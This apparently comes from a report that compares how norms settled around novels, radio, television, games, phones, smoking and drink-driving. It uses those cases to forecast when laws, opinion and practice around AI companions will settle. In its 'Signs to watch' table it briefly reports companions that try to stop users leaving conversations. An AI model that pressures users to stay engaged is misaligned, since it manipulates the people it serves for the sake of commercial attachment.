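In Centola's experiment, players always saw what their partner had typed, but media users often can't see what other people do. A caller hears how the other person answers the telephone, and an undercover shopper sees whether the cashier asks for proof of age. But a parent doesn't know how long the children next door play games. People can't come to expect restraint from others if they never see it, and a norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on that expectation.

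New equipment can also hide a habit that used to be visible. Small rented novels and bedroom televisions let people read and watch unseen, which unintentionally ended a form of supervision that had worked.

Visibility alone is not enough to settle a norm. People still use phones at dinner, in full view of everyone at the table, because nobody there has the job of saying no. A guest who objects may spoil the evening, whereas a cashier who refuses to sell a mature-rated game is following instructions. Schools fit this pattern, since teachers can both see a phone and take it away, and the rule against phones in class is close to settling again.

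A rule also has more time to settle if the product stays much the same. The telephone of 1940 did roughly what the telephone of 1900 had done, so the same manners still worked. Television in 1950 usually meant one set in the living room. By 2009 it meant several sets, plus programmes on computers and phones, so a rule about the living room no longer covered most viewing. Marshfield kept its ban on arcade games after the reason for it had gone. By the time drivers had largely stopped holding phones to their ears, many were typing on them.

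The novel counts against the idea that norms develop faster when a product is stable. It stayed much the same for 150 years, and it took the longest of the settled cases in the table. But its readership kept changing, and the worry began again as servants, then factory workers and then boys with dime novels took up reading. So a stable product may help only if its users stay much the same too.

With so few cases, we can't separate these causes. Outsiders can't easily see how much television someone watches, nobody enforces a limit, and television itself kept changing, so any of the three could explain why the norm never settled.

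### Smoking and drink-driving

Perhaps norms about media form slowly because nobody has proved that media do much harm. We can check this by looking at smoking and drink-driving, since researchers established that both kill people and pollsters measured how behaviour changed.

In 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report that linked smoking to lung cancer and found that smokers' death rate was 70% higher than nonsmokers', according to The Pulse of NH's *Smoking rate among US adults drops to record low*. The share of American adults who smoke then took about six decades to fall from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.9% in 2024, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026).

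The norm against smoking near other people also developed slowly. Moore reports that the vast majority of Americans had accepted that second-hand smoke was harmful since at least the mid-1990s. But polls did not show a majority for banning smoking in restaurants until 2005, 41 years after the Surgeon General's report. In the 2005 poll, 41% wanted a ban in workplaces, 29% wanted one in bars, and 16% wanted to make smoking illegal altogether. As with media, people accepted limits on where to smoke far sooner than a total ban.

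Moore thinks opinion changed because state and local governments had begun to restrict smoking and the public culture changed with them. The poll can't prove this, since governments may also have acted because opinion was changing. Support for a ban in all public places seems to have jumped, from 31% in 2003 to a majority in every poll from 2011, according to Riffkin's *Americans Favor Ban on Smoking in Public, but Not Total Ban*. But Gallup changed the survey in 2011 and warns that the two periods are not strictly comparable.

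People also changed the rules in their own homes, where these bans did not apply. The share of American households that allowed no smoking indoors rose from 43% in 1992–93 to 83% in 2010–11. This is the most encouraging comparison for anyone hoping families will limit a medium by themselves, but smoking is easier to notice than screen time because everyone in the house can smell it.

Britain's experience with drink-driving shows that a law may do little without a norm. Police charged their first drunk driver in 1897, and Parliament set a legal alcohol limit in 1967. Bullmore and Watkins (2012), in *How thirty years of drink drive communications saved almost 2,000 lives*, report that the share of crashes involving alcohol fell from 25% that year to 15% in 1968, then climbed above 35% by 1975. In 1979, more than half of male drivers still drank and drove every week.

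From 1979, government advertising concentrated on the risks of drunk driving. The share of young men who agreed that being caught was just bad luck fell from 55% to 26% by 1987. Social expectations changed much less. In 1979–80, 61% of male drivers said it was difficult to avoid some drinking and driving if you had any social life, and 51% still said so in 1986–87. From 1987, the advertisements addressed everyone and showed the grief that drunk drivers caused. By 1992, the share of male drivers who said this was difficult had fallen to 30%. The share of men who drove after drinking fell from 51% in 1979–80 to 37% in 1986–87 and 23% in 1996–97.

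Bullmore and Watkins worked for Leo Burnett, one of the agencies that made the advertisements, and wrote their paper to argue for the value of advertising. They therefore had an incentive to overstate the campaign's effect. Breath testing and a tougher law in 1991 also discouraged drink-driving, and expectations may have changed because fewer people were drinking and driving. Whatever the cause, their surveys show men's behaviour starting to improve several years before most men thought it was easy to refuse a drink.

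They also show a weakness in calling a practice settled once most people follow the rule. British men met that test by 1980–81, when the share who drove after drinking dipped to 49%, but in the same year 56% still thought drink-driving was hard to avoid.

By 2014, 91% of people in a British survey agreed that drink-driving was unacceptable, according to a government press release, *92% of people feel ashamed to drink and drive* (2014). In 1979, 26% of road deaths were in crashes with a driver over the limit, according to official statistics in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions*. The share was 15% in 1989, has stayed between 12% and 18% since, and was 14% in 2024. The number of these deaths kept falling, from 1,640 in 1979 to 200 in 2015, according to TransportXtra's *THINK! to mark 50 years of drink drive law with new campaign* (2017), but other road deaths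 were falling too.

The United States also made most of its progress early. The share of traffic deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes fell from 48% in 1982 to 30% in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dates most of the improvement among drivers who died to before the mid-1990s. Evidently, a minority can keep ignoring a strong norm for decades.

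Norms against smoking and drink-driving formed slowly even though there was clear proof of harm. It took about four decades for a majority of Americans to oppose smoking in restaurants, and about 25 years after Britain introduced its alcohol limit before most men there felt able to avoid drink-driving. The evidence for most claims about media harm is much weaker, so it isn't surprising that norms about media have often taken as long or longer.

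### Were the old fears empty?

People who dismiss today's worries about screens often argue that society survived novels, radio, television and video games despite critics' fears, so the latest fears are probably empty too. The blogger wyclif sets out this argument in *Cultural endosymbionts* in order to answer it, and cites Pessimists Archive as a source of many good examples.

The telephone is the best support for the argument, because researchers looked for the damage to friendship that critics had predicted and didn't find it. There is also very little evidence for the supposed epidemic of *Werther* suicides. Himmelweit and colleagues found that English children with television were no more aggressive than those without, though the BBC's programmes were mild.

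But we can't learn how often alarms are right from a collection of alarms that now look silly, because it leaves out correct warnings, such as those about cigarettes and drunk taxi drivers. The warning about using phones while driving was also correct, and phones are one of the media in the table.

Wyclif argues that media and societies adapt to each other. He compares media to endosymbionts, organisms that live inside others to the benefit of both and may have started as parasites. In his view, new media spread whether or not they are useful, and do damage at first. Societies then develop institutions that limit the damage, and the media change too. Wyclif's most interesting example is the novel. Religious critics correctly feared that fiction would compete with sermons for moral authority, but later generations came to approve of the result.

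This explains well why a fear that was reasonable at the time can look foolish later. The history of video games gives the explanation some support, since shops did change what they sold to children. The explanation is harder to test in general, because almost any outcome short of disaster can count as successful adaptation. Wyclif also admits that biological comparisons are risky. The parts of an organism all depend on its survival, while in a society some people gain from a new medium and others lose.

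In Orben's less comforting account, worries about a medium end because attention moves to a newer one, not because evidence settles them. Some scholars think interest in the old medium collapses almost at once, and others think it fades more slowly. Radio fits Orben's account closely. If she is right, the end of a worry is almost no evidence of whether it was justified.

Smoking and drink-driving partly test her view. People kept worrying about both for decades, until behaviour changed, even as newer hazards came along, because doctors and the police could count the deaths. If radio thrillers or novels had done harm on that scale, the worry would probably have lasted as well. This supports those who call the old fears empty, but only for large, countable harms. It is weak evidence about small or shared losses that no newspaper would have counted, such as the drop in attendance at dances and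 sports in Notel after television arrived.

The three accounts therefore fit different media. The worst fears about the telephone were mostly unfounded, worry about radio was mostly replaced by other worries, and shops adapted to violent games. All three accounts partly fit television.

Waiting to learn which account fits a new medium can make it harder to change how people use it. Orben cites the British scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are obvious, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Most American families didn't own a television in 1950, but by 1975, those who wanted to cut back on watching would have had to rearrange their evenings.

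## What the past timescales imply for AI companions

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out by first looking at how similar things turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained where he got the idea in an interview reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). About fifty years earlier, he and some colleagues in Jerusalem were writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. He asked each of them to write down privately when they would hand in the book, and all the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's expert on school curricula how long similar groups had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought Kahneman's group was slightly below average.

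The expert had known all this when he wrote down his guess of about two years. He had been thinking about this particular book, not textbooks in general. Kahneman didn't act on the information either, which he later called idiotic.

The 40% matter as much as the seven to ten years, just as the unsettled rules matter when estimating how long media norms take.

### Three questions that can be checked

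"How long until people use AI companions sensibly?" is too vague to forecast, because two people could look at the same country in 2035 and disagree about whether people there were doing so. These three questions have answers that anyone could look up.

1. Law: when will more than half the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a rule in force that specifically restricts what chatbots may do with minors?
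2. Opinion: when will one national poll find that most American adults accept three manners of use? These are to tell your partner about a romance with an AI, not to chat with a companion while you are with other people, and not to let a child have one without a parent's knowledge.
3. Practice: when will most American companion users keep to those manners, in two surveys at least two years apart?

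Law will probably come first. By October 2026, less than two years after Australia's parliament passed its age limit for social media, Perrino counted more than 60 countries formally exploring one, but only seven had a ban in force. Of the eleven he lists as having passed or implemented restrictions, three (Australia, Britain and Turkey) belong to the OECD. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply. Some governments oppose a full ban, including those of Estonia and Mexico, both OECD members.

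Rules for chatbots may spread faster than that, because governments can extend laws they already have. In February 2026 the British government said it would make all chatbot providers follow the illegal content duties in its Online Safety Act, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Australia's codes on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026. eSafety's *Age Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) lists chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material among the regulator's first enforcement priorities.

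More than half of OECD members are also in the European Union, so a single EU law could settle the question. The proposed EU KIDS Act would ban under-13s from social media and restrict under-15s. Much depends on whether the final text also covers chatbots. The EU's last big law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, took just over three years from proposal to full application. On that schedule, the KIDS Act would apply from around the end of 2029. A chance of about 55% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2035 seems reasonable.

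Americans quickly agreed about texting while driving and phones at dinner, probably because each rule extended one they already had. Opinion about AI companions could move nearly as fast. A rule that people should tell their partner about an AI romance similarly extends the norm of fidelity, and rules about using companions in company and about children extend those for phones. Agreement about the telephone and novels took much longer, though. The chance that a poll will show majority agreement on such rules is perhaps 65% by 2030 and 85% by 2035. Some of the remaining doubt is about whether pollsters will ask the question.

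### A worked estimate for practice

The history bears most directly on practice, so we work through that estimate in full. We take one rule from each of the six media and use the midpoint of the range where a rule's date is uncertain.

| Rule | Years from mass reach to settled practice |
|---|---|
| Smartphones: none at family dinner | more than 15 |
| Radio: parents choose what children hear | more than 22 |
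| Telephone: social calls are fine, with basic manners | 25 |
| Video games: shops and parents follow age ratings | 25 |
| Television: parents limit hours and choose programmes | more than 59 |
| Novels: read them, but choose with care | 107 |

Three of these cases are unfinished, so their figures are minimums. To find the median, we calculate the share of rules that had settled by each date, counting only the cases still under observation at that point. The smartphone and radio cases drop out before 25 years. Of the remaining four, the telephone and game ratings settled at about 25 years, while television and novels had not settled by then. Half the rules had therefore settled, so the median is about 25 years.

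Now suppose, for simplicity, that an unsettled norm has the same chance of settling every year. If half of all norms settle within 25 years, the yearly chance *p* has to satisfy

(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 2.7%.

The chance that a norm settles within the next *n* years is then 1 − 0.5^(*n*/25). Counting from the end of 2026, that gives 10% by the end of 2030 (4 years), 22% by 2035 (9 years) and 41% by 2045 (19 years).

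These numbers look more solid than they are. Dropping one medium at a time shows why.

| Cases used | Median | Chance per year | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 25 years | 2.7% | 10% | 22% | 41% |
| Without novels, radio, television or smartphones (any one) | 25 years | 2.7% | 10% | 22% | 41% |
| Without the telephone or video games (either one) | 107 years | 0.6% | 3% | 6% | 12% |

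If the telephone is left out, only one of the three rules still under observation at 25 years had settled. That left two-thirds unsettled, and the next to settle was the rule about novels, 82 years later, so the median rises from 25 years to 107. Using the limit on gaming hours in place of the age ratings would have the same effect. A forecast based on this median is weak because removing one case quadruples it.

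If the yearly chance is constant, the best estimate of it from the same six cases is the number of rules that settled divided by the total years of waiting. Three rules settled in 253 years (15 + 22 + 25 + 25 + 59 + 107), or 1.2% a year. This estimate is steadier than the median, since dropping any one medium keeps it between 0.9% and 1.5%. It gives a 20% chance by 2045, half of what the median gave.

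The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful too. No rule in the history settled within twenty years of mass reach, except perhaps the one against texting while driving, and 2030 is only five years after companions reached a quarter of American teenagers. Both methods therefore probably give too high a figure for 2030.

### Trying other reference classes

A forecast rarely has only one suitable reference class. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of forecasting whether the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will stay alive. The reference class could be North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or his family, where his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. It could also be dictators of small countries with nuclear weapons. In the interview, Kahneman advised picking several classes and thinking harder if they disagree.

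A second reference class for AI companions is all ten rules in the earlier comparison, instead of one for each medium. Four settled in a combined 345 years of waiting across the ten, which again gives a rate of 1.2% a year. A third class is health behaviour outside the media. Americans took 41 years to turn against smoking in restaurants, and British men took about 25 years to feel able to avoid drink-driving. Neither milestone is quite the same as settled practice, but their midpoint of 33 years gives a rate of 2.1% a year.

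The estimates run from 1.2% to 2.7% a year, a difference of about a factor of two, which is tolerable for a question like this. A fair starting point is 2%, which gives 8% by 2030, 17% by 2035 and 32% by 2045.

### Adjusting for what is different this time

AI companions differ from the older media in ways that should change the yearly chance. The sizes of these effects given below are rough judgements, and nobody has measured them.

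| Difference | Multiply the yearly chance by |
|---|---|
| Lessons carried over from smartphones | 1.3 |
| Early laws | 1.2 |
| Makers can change every user's companion at once | 1.4 |
| Private use | 0.6 |
| Products that change within months | 0.8 |
| Commercial pressure for attachment | 0.8 |
| Uneven evidence | 0.9 |

People can apply what they learned from a decade of arguing about phones to AI companions, and the first age rule for companion apps came much sooner after mass reach than the first for video games. But some of the borrowed lessons may be wrong. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and objects that many copy age checks and blanket bans from social media, where they haven't worked. Ambrose writes for a think tank that usually favours light regulation, but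 Australia's results so far support the point about age checks. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a workshop paper, argues more generally that sweeping comparisons between AI and earlier technologies don't identify which properties they share, so they can lead governments to apply an old remedy to a different problem. Much of the worry about social media concerns who is on it and what they see there, while much of the worry about a companion concerns how it behaves towards one person.

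This report gives early laws less weight because they bind companies, not users. The ban on texting while driving is an encouraging precedent, but it is easier to enforce because police can see a driver's phone, whereas they don't monitor private chats at home.

Companies can change their products much faster than customs change. In October 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four AI companion companies. According to eSafety, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s, Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai stopped offering free chat, and Nomi promised further age checks. But a teenager shut out of Character.AI can open ChatGPT, much as children in the 1930s switched to adult thrillers. Companies also can't make users tell their partners anything. These limits are why this factor is 1.4 rather than 3.

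The largest adjustment in the table is for private use. The four rules on children's use of radio, television, games and social media, which outsiders mostly don't see, are all still unsettled. Companion use is more private than any of those. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 39% of Americans who use AI for company or personal matters said they occasionally tell it things they would not tell other people. This privacy leaves friends little chance to form expectations about each other's use.

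Companions also keep changing while people work out how to treat them. Several of Zhang and Xie's participants lost a companion's personality and shared memories after an update. One participant regarded ChatGPT as an acquaintance, then a friend, then a romantic partner, and "downgraded" it to friend after a technical failure. Nearly half of the companion users in the American survey regularly used two or more bots or personalities, so a rule that suits one may not suit another.

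Commercial pressure matters because companies profit from attachment. When Chai closed its free chat, it came to depend on users who care enough to pay. In the same survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, while 36% wouldn't miss it at all. A subscription business has the most to gain from the 24%. With the telephone, the norm that became established was the one AT&T came to profit from.

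The uneven evidence on harm gets only a small deduction. Better trials would help, but clear proof didn't make people give up smoking quickly.

The seven factors multiply to about 0.75, which lowers the rate from 2% a year to 1.5%. The chance that most users follow the three manners is then about 6% by 2030, 13% by 2035 and 25% by 2045. Using only the three reasons for faster change gives 57% by 2045, and using only the four for slower change gives 12%. Some of the factors overlap, since laws work largely by making companies change their products.

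### Six famous cases

Six cases is a small sample, as the jump in the median showed. The cases are also not independent, because radio's critics went on to criticize television and smartphones combine several older media. Merging radio and television into one unfinished case of more than 82 years hardly changes the estimates. The median stays at 25 years, and the other method still gives 1.2% a year. But the estimates then rest on only five cases, so they should be more uncertain.

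Selection bias is a harder problem. People wrote histories of these media because they had caused alarm, and few wrote about quieter devices such as the answering machine. If norms for quieter devices formed quickly, leaving them out makes norms look slower to form than they are. Adding two hypothetical media whose norms settled in ten years would raise the estimated chance of norms settling from 1.2% to 1.8% a year, which would still leave quick settlement unlikely. AI companions may belong with the alarming cases anyway, since they have already prompted lawsuits, inquiries and about a dozen laws.

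Forecasters may also be tempted to choose whichever class gives the answer they want. *inside outside view* describes a dispute over this between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks forecasts should start from a class of similar past cases, not from an attempt to picture what will happen. Yudkowsky replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing its own preferred class. To counter this, the report shows several classes and how far apart their answers are, but choosing which classes to include still requires judgement.

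### A medium that talks back

The most serious objection is that AI companions may not belong in the same category as novels and television, because they answer. One test is whether companions differ from the six media more than the six differ from one another. A novel and a telephone are already very different. So far, a companion looks like a mixture of familiar media, since it is private like a novel, conversational like a telephone, and responsive like a game.

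Unlike earlier media, AI companions offer conversation with nobody at the other end to take offence. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews research showing that people apply manners such as politeness to computers even when they know they are dealing with a computer. However, people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less bound to cooperate in return. In one experiment the paper describes, participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage vanished when participants learned that their partner was a bot.

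Some norms for AI companions will probably form more slowly. Telephone manners formed partly because a bored or insulted person could hang up. A companion has no interest in avoiding boredom or insults, so only family and friends can object to how someone uses it, and they often don't know.

It could also speed up the development of norms, though, because a companion can advise people on how to use it. Unlike a novel, it can suggest that a distressed user call a friend or relative. Companies could build companions that do this, and a rule repeated in millions of conversations might spread faster than one in an etiquette book. Whether they will depends on the commercial pressures above. For now, companions seem similar enough to older media for the history to be a starting point, but different enough that the figures for 2045 deserve little confidence.

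### Slow change and deliberate adaptation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect slow change for other reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, and that inventing methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

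That fits a 25% chance by 2045 well. It also suggests that the count of years may have started too early. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Similarly, far more American teenagers have tried an AI companion than use one for emotional support. If mass reach should mean regular use for companionship, companions haven't achieved it yet, and every date here moves later.

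Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that there is a good reason AI feels different from earlier technologies. People who got the internet at home in the 1990s had often practised at work or at a friend's house, and the early service was too slow and expensive to use much. New AI features reach everyone at once, without this gradual introduction, so people can start using a companion with a convincing voice without having practised on a less capable one.

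They would be sceptical of the estimates themselves. They note that AI companions took most observers by surprise, and that the social effects of AI three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess". Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose 2021 essay was strikingly accurate about AI technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later agreed. This is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios of life with companions in 2035. It is a weaker reason to distrust a base rate, which doesn't require anyone to imagine that life, but a base rate can't be used to predict something without precedent.

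*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to concluding that AI is continuous with past technologies, when the effects may be gradual only at first. For companions, the disagreement is about whether they will remain roughly the same kind of product long enough for customs to form. If they become much more capable every year, the six media are a poor guide after the first few years, and the estimate for 2045 could be badly wrong in either direction.

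A third group of writers asks how societies could adapt on purpose. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cycle of three steps: identify and assess a risk, do the same for possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The paper calls a society resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle well. Societies rarely measured whether their responses to older media worked. The exception was the Federal Trade Commission's tests of video game sales, and the rule they measured is one of the few restraints that became a settled norm.

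Governments can now pass a law and evaluate it quickly. Australia published the first evaluation of its social media law in August 2026, 21 months after passing it. At that speed, a government could complete about five such cycles by 2035. This is the best argument for a higher estimate than past timescales suggest, at least for the rules about children.

The methods that might reach people at home are less developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists media literacy programmes among the ways to build resilience, but judges current efforts uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure a society's ability to adapt, and notes a tension between preserving existing structures and changing them. The same tension applies to AI companions, because a society could succeed either by extending today's ideas of fidelity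 and friendship or by developing customs that would look odd today. A survey written in 2026 would probably miss the second kind of success.

### Signs to watch

The passage of time alone will change the forecast little. If AI companions go until 2035 without a settled norm, the estimate will include 263 years of waiting instead of 253, which lowers the yearly chance only from 1.19% to 1.14%. Specific developments should change the forecast more.

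| By | What to check | Raises the estimate | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | New York's chatbot law, in force from January 2027 | A penalty or order changes a major product | A court blocks the law |
| End of 2027 | Australian children with accounts on restricted platforms (42% in spring 2026) | Below 20% | Back above 50% |
| End of 2028 | Companions that try to stop users leaving (over a third of goodbyes in one study) | Below 10% | No change |
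| End of 2028 | Companion users who tell AI things they tell nobody else (39% in 2026) | Below 30% | Above 50% |
| End of 2029 | The EU KIDS Act | Applies, and restricts chatbots | Stalls, or leaves them out |
| End of 2030 | Young Americans who hide an AI romance, at least in part (55% in 2026) | Below 40% | Above 60% |

The results from the EU and New York would mainly change the estimate for law. The figures on secrecy matter most for practice, because they come closest to measuring whether people can see what others do. If both figures fell that far, it would be reasonable to drop the deduction for private use, which would raise the yearly chance from 1.5% to 2.5% and the chance by 2045 from 25% to 38%.

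Some of the evidence will be easier to get than it was for television. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that New York's law creates a public complaints website and that California's new risk assessments will be published every year. Complaints are a poor measure of harm because they depend on publicity, but it would be encouraging if they fell while use grew.

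A drop in newspaper coverage of AI companions would not in itself be a good sign, as the case of radio shows. If a newer technology replaces companions in the headlines around 2030, the surveys on secrecy and children's use will matter more and may be harder to fund.
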